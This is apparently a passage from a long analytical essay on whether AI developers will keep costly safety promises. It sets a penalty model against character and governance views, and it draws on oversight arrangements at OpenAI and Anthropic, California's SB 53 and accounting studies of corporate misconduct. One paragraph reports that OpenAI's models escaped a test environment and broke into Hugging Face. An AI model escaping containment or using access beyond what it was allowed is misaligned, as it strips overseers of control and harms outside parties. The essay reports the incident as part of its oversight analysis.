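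Suppose the company could gain $10 million by backing out of a deal with a partner. The partner would almost certainly notice, so p is 0.9, and the company would then lose $3 million per period. R is 0.9 × $3 million × 9 = $24.3 million, well above the $10 million gain, so even a company with an integrity cost of zero keeps the deal.

Suppose the company could gain 500 by releasing a model that it had promised to withhold. Outsiders have an even chance of discovering the breach, and the company would then lose 20 per period. R is 0.5 × 20 × 9 = 90, so the company keeps this promise only if c is at least 410. The same company, with the same people and values, could therefore keep every promise to its partners and still break its safety promise.

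In the model, the maximum fine of $1 million for violating California's SB 53 would add at most 0.5 to R. Each partner who would leave over a known safety breach, at the same cost of 3 per period, would add 13.5. A company with no integrity cost would keep the safety promise only if at least 31 such partners would leave.

The results are very sensitive to how much the company cares about the future. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the last term in R falls from 9 to 1. The expected penalty for breaking the safety promise drops from 90 to 10, and for the partner deal it drops from 24.3 to 2.7, so a company with no integrity cost now breaks both. d could fall like this at a company that is running out of money, or at a rich one whose leaders believe that whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI will win for good. The official could not predict the change from the company's years of fair dealing.

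Rivals can weaken a company's incentive to keep a promise to delay a release. If they will release comparable models anyway, a company that waits loses customers and may prevent little harm. Anthropic made a similar argument about competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### What conduct reveals about integrity cost

The character view's argument about petty dishonesty left out penalties. Once they are included, what matters is the gap between the gain and the expected penalty. Three examples show what the official could infer:

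| What the company did | Gain from a breach (g) | Expected penalty (R) | What this shows about c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a deal with a partner | 10 | 24.3 | Nothing |
| Broke a promise for a small gain | 30 | 18 | c is below 12 |
| Kept a promise at real cost | 300 | 50 | c is at least 250 |

The first row describes most of what companies call fair dealing. An honest company and a cynical one will both keep a promise when doing so is profitable, so the official can't tell from a kept promise which kind she is dealing with. Even honouring a billion-dollar contract shows nothing about a company's integrity if breaking it would have cost the company two billion in court.

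The other two rows are informative to different degrees. A company whose integrity cost is below 12 will certainly break a safety promise that requires an integrity cost of 410, as long as its integrity cost is the same in both dealings. A company that gave up 300 to keep its word has an integrity cost of at least 250, which is high but might still be less than 410.

The official also has to guess what penalty the executives expected, and a wrong guess can wipe out most of the evidence from good conduct while hardly affecting the evidence from a breach. Suppose the executives in the third example feared a leak by their own staff and put the expected penalty, R, at 290 rather than 50. Their restraint then shows only that c is at least 10. If the executives in the second example were sure that nobody would ever find out, R was zero and c is below 30 rather than 12, which is still far below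 410.

Restraint is even harder to interpret when a company publicizes it. A company that announces it is holding back a model may be building a reputation, like the player in Kreps and Wilson's game, and R should include the loss of that reputation. Restraint that was discovered by accident years later would be better evidence of integrity.

Breaches can mislead the official too. In the model, every breach is a choice somebody made after weighing the gain against the penalty. Anthropic's three-day delay in finishing its evaluations, for example, is evidence about its integrity cost only if someone knowingly let the deadline pass. If the staff lost track of the deadline, the delay is evidence about the company's competence.

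### If integrity cost differs between areas

In the model so far, a company has one integrity cost for all its promises, which is close to assuming that the character view is right. Dupont and Karpoff do not assume this. They point out that customers may trust a barista to make good coffee but be wise not to lend him money. A person who sells a bad car to a neighbour may also suffer a much greater social loss than one who sells it to a stranger from out of town.

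If a company's integrity cost varies between dealings, evidence from petty dishonesty is much less decisive. Suppose a company has cheated a partner, showing that its integrity cost in such dealings is below 12. It might still keep the safety promise if its executives would feel more than 34 times worse about breaking that one. Such a large difference is plausible for someone who squeezes suppliers but would be horrified to release a deadly model. For the company that showed an integrity cost of 250, a factor of about 1.6 would be enough.

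Someone who holds the character view can accept that an executive's integrity costs differ between dealings but argue that they tend to rise and fall together. An executive who will cheat a partner for very little probably has a lower integrity cost on safety than most executives, even if it is far above 12. The official should then lower her estimate, but by less than the simple model implies. How much less depends on how closely the two costs are related.

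On the incentive view, the size of the gain matters more than any of this. Dupont and Karpoff mention Bernie Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, as someone who may have sacrificed a great deal of social standing because the gains were so large. If a release were worth 5,000 rather than 500, the company would need an integrity cost of 4,910 to withhold it, so whether that cost was 12 or 250 would hardly matter. This seems to me the view's best argument about frontier AI, where companies may come to believe that almost everything depends on staying ahead.

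On the structure view, the official should first ask who in the company feels bound by the promise. A safety team may care deeply about it but lack the power to stop the launch. Outside checks also matter because they raise the chance that a broken promise will be discovered, which raises R.

A weakness of the incentive view is that it can explain almost anything after the event, because an outsider can always suppose some hidden gain or penalty that makes a company's behaviour look self-interested. Samin's explanation of Anthropic's better conduct over the Californian safety bill is an example. The view is testable only if people use it to predict when misconduct will rise and fall, so evidence on timing, such as Raghunandan's test involving wage theft, is valuable.

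The incentive view also predicts that companies with the same incentives will behave alike. Suppose two AI companies stood to gain about as much from a release and ran about the same risk of discovery, yet one repeatedly held its models back while the other did not. That difference would be hard to explain by incentives.

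## The view that trust depends on the task and on outside checks

Two AI companies with the same incentives might still behave differently if somebody at one of them can overrule the chief executive. On the structure view, the official should therefore begin with who can stop the release and what they will know when they decide. How the company treats its suppliers tells her little unless the same people make both decisions under the same checks. (Misconduct in different areas may still go together on this view, because weak internal controls can let all of it through.)

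### Trusted to do what?

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts. In Russell Hardin's formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses, "A trusts B to do X", and B has to be competent and willing to do it. The question "Is this company trustworthy?" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out X. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mentioned competent and honest friends whom she would not trust to post a letter, because they are forgetful.

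In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that we rarely need to know whether someone is trustworthy overall. Usually we need to judge a particular claim or commitment. She also doubted that anyone could establish overall trustworthiness, partly because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness. A company that planned to break its safety promise would have good reason to look honest in the dealings the official can see.

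Some philosophers want to keep a broader notion of trustworthiness. Nancy Potter describes "full trustworthiness" as the virtue of being disposed to be trustworthy towards everyone, which is close to the character view. Karen Jones objects that two people may count on you for incompatible things. You would then have to let one of them down, and nobody can be required to display a vice. AI companies face this conflict when investors are counting on a launch and the public is counting on a delay.

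The official may not even need the word "trust". Hawley argued in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* that we could describe organisations as merely reliable or unreliable at particular tasks, and lose little by doing so. Trust, unlike reliance, leaves us open to betrayal, but that difference doesn't matter to an official who only wants to forecast what a company will do. Reliance also fits better with outside checks, since the more closely we monitor and constrain people, the less we are trusting them.

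### Promising too much

Hawley's *How to be trustworthy* gave a more demanding account for individuals, defining trustworthiness as "avoiding unfulfilled commitments". Motive doesn't matter on this account, but competence does, because people shouldn't take on commitments they can't meet. Over-promising is therefore a fault in itself. According to the University of St Andrews' *How to be Trustworthy* (2019), a short summary of the book, people who commit themselves to too much become untrustworthy even if their intentions are good.

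Anthropic was wrong to make its 2023 pledge to pause if it had no good reason to think it could stop while its rivals carried on, even if everyone involved meant it. Withdrawing the pledge openly was more honest than ignoring it, but doesn't obviously make up for the original fault. A company that revises a public promise releases itself from it, whereas between friends that is usually up to the person who received the promise.

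Under this definition, a company can avoid unfulfilled commitments by making none. Hawley accepted that people who commit to too little can be bad colleagues or citizens. A developer that promises nothing has a clean record but gives the official nothing to rely on. The account is also less helpful when a commitment is only implied, as with the assurance Anthropic's leaders allegedly gave about not pushing the frontier.

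### Is "untrustworthy" too vague?

Samin's post about Anthropic drew a long argument on this point. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that there was evidence of Anthropic doing "various shady things" and that somebody should collect it. But he called "Anthropic is untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim" and asked whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other AI companies, companies in general or people in general. Ngo wanted critics to name a standard of behaviour and measure the company against it.

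He also complained that the post didn't distinguish deceit from changes of mind, which leaders sometimes need to make. He thought outsiders underestimate how many matters these leaders handle at once, and how easily even a broadly trustworthy leader can fail to follow through on a few.

Ngo disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. That might make him unsympathetic to critics of AI companies, but it doesn't obviously explain why he would defend Anthropic, an OpenAI rival.

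Samin replied that a conclusion doesn't have to be nuanced to be true, and that a system with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole. He asked Ngo which parts of the post were unfair. Ngo answered that the whole post was a problem because readers could not easily tell Samin's evidence from his inferences.

Another commenter thought that the company's intent was irrelevant, and that the question was whether to assume it will keep its commitments when it has incentives to break them. This is a much better question than whether Anthropic is trustworthy, because it specifies a task and a circumstance. It also weakens Ngo's point about juggling. If a company drops a safety promise because its leaders were overloaded, the official still loses what was promised, and on Hawley's account the leaders should have promised less.

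But the commenter can't dismiss intent altogether. A company that changed its policy because it learned something may well keep the new one under pressure, but a company that changes its policy whenever the policy becomes expensive will not. Ngo was right that a forecaster has to tell these two kinds of company apart.

Another commenter called it a sort of "type error" to speak of trusting Anthropic at all, because executives, staff, directors, trustees and investors all influence different decisions. Someone else replied that the company still acts, and outsiders can ask whether it will do what it says. Samin said he hoped to encourage governance that would work even if leaders weren't trustworthy.

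### What checks can do

O'Neill thought that systems of accountability work by penalising untrustworthy behaviour and by giving outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. Many fail at one or both. She mentioned school targets that distort teaching, and consent forms that protect doctors from liability but that patients can't understand. Similarly, capability thresholds could distort a company's behaviour by tempting it to underrate its model's capabilities, and a long technical risk report could be too hard for outsiders to understand.

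A committee with the power to stop a release will use it only if it hears about the problem, recognises that it is serious and is willing to act. If, for illustration, each of these had an 80% chance of happening once the previous one had, the committee would stop only about half of the dangerous releases (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

A company's reporting lines mostly affect whether it hears about problems with its models. If the people who test a model report to the head of product, their pay and promotion depend on the person whose launch they would delay by raising a problem. Whistleblower protection gives them another way to report the problem if a manager withholds it.

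Outside assessors are less exposed to this pressure, though they still depend on the company for access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot that places assessors from four organisations, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This improves on frameworks that did not promise outside evaluators the freedom to report. But the pilot is voluntary, so OpenAI can presumably end it.

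### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue its stated mission. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model under what OpenAI (2025) described as "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Fortune (2025) reported that the committee had four members and was led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

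The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further conditions before they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says the most important one requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

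The campaign found no public sign that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time. The committee's right to halt a release is of little use against a danger that arises during testing if its members learn of the danger only afterwards. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test weeks earlier and advised that stopping it "was not required". Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard anything by then.

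The two boards also overlap heavily. According to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors don't also sit on the company's board. If two separate boards each had an even chance of objecting to a dangerous release, and decided independently, at least one would object three times out of four. If the same people sat on both, the chance would fall to one in two.

The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined the board and the safety committee in September 2026. The agreement with California required a second such director within a year, and the Report Card dismisses Christiano's appointment as the bare minimum. The appointment may still improve the committee's judgement. The OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate".

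Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its main check is a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the Trust has five trustees, who hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the directors they chose now form a majority of the board. Existing trustees pick new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company. Anthropic lists selecting directors and giving advice as the Trust's work, but does not list stopping a particular release.

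The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that, as a "failsafe", a large enough majority of stockholders can amend the Trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority grows over time. AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had not published the thresholds, that a few big investors such as Amazon and Google might be able to meet them, and that the threat alone could keep trustees from acting against stockholders' wishes. This criticism predates the Trust choosing most of the board, and it describes what stockholders could do rather than anything they have done.

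For the official's question, OpenAI's arrangement looks better on paper because its committee can delay a specific model and has apparently done so. Anthropic's trustees are more removed from the company's financial interests, but they act mainly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to influence a launch that is weeks away. The Trust might do more to shape the company's goals over several years.

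### What the law adds

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, though the company chooses what goes into it. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, not its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the legal document that California enforces and found several promises only in the Preparedness Framework. One is to stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level in certain areas. The Preparedness Framework also commits OpenAI to work with outside evaluators, while under the legal document it "may solicit and obtain input". The legal document mostly covers models released to the public, leaving out many that OpenAI uses only internally. So OpenAI could apparently break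 its promise to stop development without violating the legal document. But its statements about that promise might still violate SB 53, which separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also lets a large developer revise its framework, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have exposed the unannounced edits that Stelling and colleagues had to find by comparing versions, but it doesn't stop a developer from dropping a promise before anyone needs it.

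The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties for the most capable models. A company that left the code would have to satisfy regulators another way. OpenAI's legal framework is also its public summary under the code, so European officials may see a fuller document than the public does.

SB 53 also bars retaliation against staff who assess catastrophic risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. It is uncertain how much this helps in practice. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026, wrote to its oversight bodies that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also say that employees used to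 be encouraged to draw on outside safety experts, and they deny being the source of a press leak. This is only their side of the dispute. But if staff are afraid even of ordinary conversations with outsiders, a law that protects formal reports of grave danger will not bring out much of what they know.

### Who can change the checks?

A company's leaders can often rewrite the structure meant to restrain them. They can also appoint friends to the committee that oversees them or give it no staff. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, but he was back within days. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who have since joined both boards run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This doesn't prove bad faith, but if unscrupulous leaders could undo a structure, anyone who relies on it is relying on the leaders' character.

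A defender of the structure view can answer that some checks are much harder to undo than others:

| Check | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The company |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The Foundation's board, within its agreements with two states |
| Anthropic's Trust | A large enough majority of stockholders, or stockholders and trustees together |
| SB 53 | California's legislature, or Congress by overriding state law |

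The leaders' character matters most in the first row of the table and least in the last. OpenAI's restructuring is a fair example of an outside check that held up against a determined company. After nearly a year of talks, the attorneys general won 20 concessions, though critics still consider the new arrangement weaker than the one it replaced. Companies can also influence laws by lobbying the legislators who write them, and the threat of a fine won't deter a company if the attorney general never seeks one.

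This reply keeps much of the structure view, but character still matters in one respect. The official has to ask whether the company's leaders will leave the checks alone, and some of their conduct in other matters bears directly on that. Misleading directors, punishing staff who raise concerns and trying to weaken inspection laws are relevant in a way that paying suppliers late is not, because they affect whether anyone will be able to stop the release or find out about it later. Even this conduct has to be interpreted carefully, since a company may oppose a bill because it honestly thinks the bill is badly drafted.

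Cooperation with the checks is harder to interpret. According to Kolter, OpenAI's leaders accepted two formal delays without complaint. If each delay held up a minor model for a few days, that is weak evidence of what they would do if the committee tried to hold back their best model while a rival launched its own.

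## Does wrongdoing in one area predict wrongdoing in another?

If companies have a lasting character, those that break labour or pollution laws should also be more likely to mislead their investors. Accounting researchers have tested this on thousands of companies listed on American stock markets. Most use fines and other enforcement actions to measure a company's misconduct in one area, then check whether the same company publishes false accounts.

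On the whole, companies with worse records do. But the link is weak, and researchers disagree about what causes it.

### Bad records and false accounts

Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) built one of the largest datasets for *Profiling*. It contains US enforcement records from 1994 to 2011 on product safety, competition law and the treatment of workers, plus figures on toxic emissions. They found at least one problem in these areas in 22,885 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year), about 22% of the total.

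They ranked each company against the rest of its industry in each of the four areas and averaged the rankings over five years. They then checked whether companies with worse records were more likely to publish false accounts the following year, after adjusting for size, age, profitability and ten other characteristics.

The mildest sign of false accounts is a restatement, a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Kedia and colleagues also looked separately at restatements that correct inflated figures, class-action lawsuits by investors, and enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The table compares a company with an average record to one whose record is one standard deviation worse, a fairly ordinary difference between companies.

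| Sign of false accounts | Average record | Worse record | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any restatement | 12% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Restatement of inflated figures | 0.8% | 0.9% | 12.5% |
| SEC enforcement | 0.44% | 0.55% | 25% |
| Investor class action | 0.9% | 1.0% | 11.1% |

The link remained after accounting for executives' pay and several measures of governance. It was less robust in comparisons between each offender and a similar company with a clean record, where it held for restatements in general and for SEC enforcement, but not for the other two.

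The measure of past misconduct is crude. It doesn't account for how serious each violation was. A product recall counts against a company, even though a careful company might recall a doubtful product sooner than a careless one. The environmental score measures toxic emissions relative to sales, not violations.

In *Non-financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements*, Miller (2024) used a larger and more recent collection of penalties, covering 6,297 companies between 2000 and 2019. She matched companies that regulators had penalised in a given year with similar companies that they hadn't. A penalised company was about 1.5 percentage points more likely to restate its earnings in the same year, against an average of 8.7%. It was 7.5 points more likely to do so in some later year of the study, against an average of 22%.

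The second figure is the most impressive in this literature, but it depends heavily on the matching. The raw correlations Miller publishes imply a gap of only about 2 points for later restatements and 0.2 points for those in the same year, so an official who simply sorted companies into penalised and unpenalised would learn very little about which ones restate. Penalised companies tend to be older, and older companies restate less often, which partly hides the link until she adjusts for age. Her adjustments don't include company size, though, and large companies have more sites for regulators to inspect.

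According to Miller, Altamuro, Gray and Zhang found that American drug companies which failed government inspections were also more likely to restate their accounts, even though factory hygiene and bookkeeping seem to have little to do with each other. A link between neighbouring areas is less surprising. *Firms violating non-accounting securities laws more likely to breach GAAP* (*Phys.org*, 2019) reports that companies with earlier offences including insider trading and stock manipulation were more likely to break accounting rules later. Both kinds of offence harm investors, and the SEC enforces the rules against both.

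Misconduct in one area can also replace misconduct in another. Horne (2018), in *On dimensions of corporate misbehavior*, found signs of both patterns in 187 cases of misconduct against people other than shareholders. Companies were more likely to misrepresent their finances while the misconduct was going on. But Horne also found some evidence that they had fewer SEC enforcement actions and fewer weaknesses in their internal controls, which could mean they were cheating customers and employees instead of shareholders.

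### Relative and absolute risk

A 25% increase in SEC enforcement is small in absolute terms because the base rate is 0.44%. The SEC would take action over a given year's accounts against about 44 of 10,000 companies with an average record, and about 55 of 10,000 with the worse record. An official who distrusted every company in the worse group would therefore distrust about 9,945 that faced no action.

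Even a dreadful record doesn't change this much. Suppose a company ranked in the worst tenth of its industry in all four areas for five years running. Extending the formula that Kedia and colleagues used gives it a risk of roughly 1.2% a year, compared with 0.4% for a company with a spotless record. The risk is three times as high and still very low. (This is a rough extrapolation, and the SEC misses some false accounts, so the true rates are higher for both companies.)

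Nobody knows the base rate for breaking a costly safety promise. If it were 1%, a 25% increase would bring it to 1.25%, and the official could mostly ignore the difference. If it were 40%, the same increase would bring it to 50%, which might well change her decision. But she can't assume the relative increase would be the same at every base rate, because a 25% increase on 90% would give an impossible 112.5%.

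Bad records are also common. *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct* (Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski, 2022) cites an estimate by Soltes that a listed American company has a 23% chance of being sanctioned in any given year. If each year were independent of the last, 73% of companies would be sanctioned at least once in five years. The true share is lower, because regulators catch the same companies repeatedly. The worst group in Kedia and colleagues' data, the "repeat offenders", had violations in 81% of years, while "sporadic offenders" had them in 10%. So the official shouldn't give much weight to a single fine, but a company that breaks some rule almost every year is unusual.

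### Three possible causes

Miller describes three reasons why misconduct in different areas might go together:

- Culture: people throughout the company think that results matter more than rules.
- Shared internal controls: the same weak procedures fail to catch problems in several areas.
- Shared incentives: the same financial pressure leads managers to underpay staff, skip maintenance and inflate profits.

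These correspond roughly to the character, structure and incentive views. If the cause is culture, a company's labour violations should make the official doubt its safety promises too. If it is weak controls, she should worry that the company will miss a dangerous test result, even if its leaders mean well. If it is incentives, she should ask whether the pressure that led to the old violations also applies to the new model.

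Weak internal controls are a plausible explanation for why wrongdoing in one area might predict wrongdoing in another, because some controls, such as internal audit and codes of conduct, cover a whole company. In the drug industry, Altamuro, Gray and Zhang found that companies with weak controls were more likely both to fail inspections and to restate their accounts. Weak controls would also explain why bad records are associated with restatements in particular, since most restatements correct honest mistakes.

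Other evidence is less favourable. Past violations still predicted false accounts when Kedia and colleagues allowed for whether a company had reported a serious weakness in its controls. This isn't decisive, because only 7% of their sample reported such a weakness, and a company with very poor controls might not notice them. Miller cites a study of Taiwanese companies by Chang and colleagues, which found no link between weak controls over operations and restatements.

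*Accountability for Flawed Corporate Culture* (Hill and Shapira, 2026) argues that good formal controls matter little without a good culture. Its main examples are Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests; Wells Fargo, where staff opened fake accounts; and Boeing, whose 737 Max crashed twice. It says companies of this kind have well-funded compliance programmes, properly constituted boards and carefully written codes of ethics. But Hill and Shapira picked these companies because they had failed, and similar programmes may have prevented scandals at other companies.

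Culture is hard to measure directly, so many researchers infer it from violations. This is somewhat circular, because culture is supposed to explain the violations. Employees' opinions are a more independent measure. Zhou and Makridis's *Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* found that adding employees' ratings of their companies to conventional financial data improved predictions of financial misconduct. Employees might give low ratings because they already know about the misconduct. In that case the ratings reveal misconduct more than they measure character, but the official could still use them.

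Eugster and colleagues studied 2,844 companies and found that those with more women on their boards tended to have fewer environmental, safety and financial violations, but more violations of employment and health-related laws. This isn't what one would expect if one culture governed everything a company did, because the same features would then go with good conduct in every area.

### Testing culture against incentives

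Aneesh Raghunandan, an accounting researcher, proposed using timing to distinguish the effects of culture from those of incentives in *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, a 2019 CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of an early version of his research. Culture changes slowly, so if it is the cause, a company with violations this year should also be more likely to have false accounts in earlier and later years. Incentives can change quickly. A company about to miss its profit target might inflate its accounts and put off maintenance in the same year, but it has no reason to put off maintenance the next year to meet a target that has already passed.

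He reported that false accounts were associated with violations that save money quickly, such as wage theft (illegally underpaying staff), in the same year but not in the years before or after. Violations that pay off slowly, such as Volkswagen's, began only after the false accounts did. He concluded that the link reflected deliberate choices rather than culture.

The published version, *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment* (Raghunandan, 2021), reached a different result. It compared each company with itself in other years and found no overall link between wage theft and financial misconduct in the same year. It focused on wage theft because the Department of Labor records when each violation began and ended, while most agencies give only the date of detection or settlement.

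The link appeared only when he separated the period before regulators caught the wage theft from the period afterwards. The average risk of financial misconduct in his sample was 4.0%. The risk was about 2.2% while a company's wage theft went undetected, and it nearly doubled to 4.3% once regulators caught the company. His explanation is that a company that boosts its profits by underpaying staff has less need to falsify its accounts. When the Department of Labor catches it, further wage theft becomes riskier, so it starts falsifying its accounts instead.

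The estimates are imprecise, and the fall to 2.2% only just meets the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. The difference between 4.0% and 4.3% is too small to mean anything. But if Raghunandan is right, good conduct in one area can accompany undiscovered bad conduct in another. An AI company could, in principle, find it easier to be honest with investors because it was saving money on safety tests.

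His evidence that incentives cause wage theft is stronger. Companies were 13.7% more likely to commit it in years when they only just met stock analysts' profit forecasts. He also used court rulings that changed whether executives in different parts of the United States were personally liable for wage theft. The share of companies committing wage theft rose by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 9.4%, where the courts reduced executives' liability, and fell by about 2 points where they increased it. The rulings are unlikely to have changed these companies' cultures.

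But culture, or something like it, may affect how companies respond to pressure. Raghunandan checked whether each company had recently committed violations other than wage theft. Companies without such a record were no more likely to steal wages in years when they only just met the forecasts. For companies with a record, the likelihood rose by about 3 percentage points in those years. In other years, companies with a record were, if anything, slightly less likely to steal wages.

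Of the results in these studies, this one is closest to the official's question about which companies will give way when a promise becomes expensive. Past violations helped to identify them. But it is a single result from a paper with many tests, and it concerns a financial target rather than a race with a rival.

### Why the studies disagree

Kedia and colleagues found that a company's violations over five years predict false accounting. Raghunandan found that penalties for labour, consumer and environmental violations do not predict it, except those for wage theft. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things.

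Raghunandan's failure to find a link is weak evidence against the character view because he compared companies with themselves over time, whereas Kedia and colleagues mostly compared different companies. His method is good for detecting the effect of changing incentives, but it removes the lasting differences between companies that the character view is about. If one company stole wages and falsified its accounts at a steady rate every year, and another never did either, comparing the two would show a strong link. Comparing each company with itself over time would show none, because neither changes.

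If the official is choosing which of several developers to trust, she should pay more attention to Kedia and colleagues. If she has dealt with one developer for years and it has just been fined, Raghunandan's results are more relevant, and they suggest that the fine should hardly change how much she trusts it.

Timing probably explains some of the conflict as well. The average case of wage theft in Raghunandan's data lasted 817 days. Suppose a struggling company neglects safety and inflates its profits from 2005 to 2008, and inspectors catch the safety violations in 2006. Kedia and colleagues' method would count the 2006 violations as predicting the false accounts of 2007, although both came from the same financial trouble. A five-year record of violations might therefore reflect sustained financial pressure rather than a bad culture.

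Miller's results have a related problem. She recorded the year a company issued a restatement, which can be long after it published the false figures. Some of the later restatements in her study must concern accounts that were already false when the regulator imposed the penalty. Penalties are therefore useful for finding existing misconduct, but less useful for predicting new misconduct. When a developer is punished for something else, an official might do better to check for safety tests it has already skipped than to try to predict whether it will skip the next one.

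The timing test is also less decisive than it looks. Pressure can last for years, so incentives could produce a link between one year's violations and the next year's false accounts. A bad culture might lead to violations only when the company is under pressure, in which case the violations would all occur in the same year. Raghunandan's result about companies with a record fits this second possibility quite well.

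### Executives' private conduct

*Executives' "Off-The-Job" Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2012) draws on background checks of executives at 109 companies where the SEC had found fraud and 109 similar companies where it hadn't. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record, for anything from a speeding ticket to domestic violence, were more likely to commit fraud themselves.

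A fraudulent company might simply attract executives with records. To account for this, Davidson and colleagues also compared the chief executive with the finance chief at the same company, for 75 of the fraudulent companies. They got similar results.

However, a chief executive's legal record did not predict fraud by other people in the company, or honest errors in its accounts. Chief executives who owned luxury cars, boats or houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but their companies had more fraud by other insiders and more accounting errors. The gap grew the longer they stayed in charge. Davidson and colleagues suggest that these executives ran their companies more loosely.

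These findings suggest that an executive's private lawbreaking should worry the official mainly when he makes the release decision himself. If her concern is that staff mistakes will go unnoticed, how tightly he runs the company matters more. Neither finding provides a usable estimate of the size of the effect. Half the companies in the sample were fraudulent, far more than in the real world, and Davidson and colleagues warn that this limits what can be inferred about effect sizes.

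*Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings* (Griffin, Kruger and Maturana, 2019) links even marital infidelity to misconduct at work. Police officers and financial advisers who had used a website for arranging affairs were significantly more likely to commit professional misconduct. Companies whose chief executive or chief financial officer had used it were more than twice as likely to engage in corporate misconduct, and differences in region, company and culture did not explain the result.

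This is some of the best evidence for the character view, because cheating on a spouse brings a company no financial gain. Shared incentives or weak accounting procedures therefore seem unlikely to explain the link. A general taste for risk might, but an executive who enjoys risk could still be honest about the risks he takes. The link is also too weak to predict most people's behaviour. If 5% of companies engaged in misconduct when neither executive used the site, and 10% did when one of them had, 90% of the companies run by the site's users would still have behaved properly.

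Kedia and colleagues followed 298 chief executives who had each led more than one company. Who was in charge made a significant difference to the risk of false accounts in six of their eight tests. The company's own record also remained significant in six of the eight. So an official who has lost faith in a developer because of its chief executive should revise her view when he leaves, but still take the company's record into account.

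Even this doesn't prove that executives bring misconduct with them. Companies with low standards may look for a leader who shares them, as Kedia and colleagues acknowledge.

### Who gets caught

All these researchers depend on misconduct that somebody detected, which can bias their results because regulators don't catch offenders at random. According to *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (2012), a company's distance from the SEC's offices and the career concerns of the SEC's lawyers influence which cases the agency pursues.

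Uneven scrutiny can make two kinds of misconduct look linked when they aren't. Suppose two groups of companies falsify their accounts equally often, in 4% of years. Regulators and journalists watch the first group closely and catch half of the cases, but only a quarter in the second group. The recorded rates will then be 2% and 1%. The first group will probably also have more recorded labour and safety violations, because more people are looking for them. A researcher would wrongly conclude that companies with more labour and safety violations are twice as likely to falsify their accounts.

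There is some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. SEC officials told Kedia and colleagues anonymously that the agency relied mainly on tips from whistleblowers, not on other agencies' records. Raghunandan read the investor lawsuits in his sample and found that none mentioned wage violations. But relying on whistleblowers could cause the same problem, because a company whose employees feel free to report misconduct will have more of every kind on record than one whose employees are afraid to speak.

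Undetected misconduct can also hide a real link, because researchers count some companies that broke the rules as clean. The published figures could therefore be too high or too low.

The official faces the same difficulty with AI companies, because journalists investigate the famous ones most. Before comparing the companies' records, she would need to know how hard people had looked for misconduct at each one.

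### From fines to safety promises

Kedia and colleagues found that false accounts were more strongly related to the record of a company's industry than to the company's own record. If the same is true of AI, the official would learn more from how AI developers in general treat rules than from how two of them differ.

A violation is also more informative in an industry where it is rare. In Raghunandan's data, 38% of firm-years in healthcare had detected wage theft, compared with 8% in the information industry, which includes many technology companies. He reported in his CLS Blue Sky Blog post that wage theft was a better sign of financial misconduct in industries where it was less common, presumably because it was less likely to be sloppiness. The official should therefore discount conduct that is normal among AI developers, such as fighting copyright lawsuits, and look for things that one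 developer does and its rivals don't.

A larger problem is that these researchers studied violations of the law, whereas most safety promises are voluntary. On the incentive view, a clean legal record is therefore poor evidence that a company will keep a voluntary promise. A bad record might be better evidence that it won't, because a company that breaks the law despite enforcement has little reason to keep a promise that nobody enforces.

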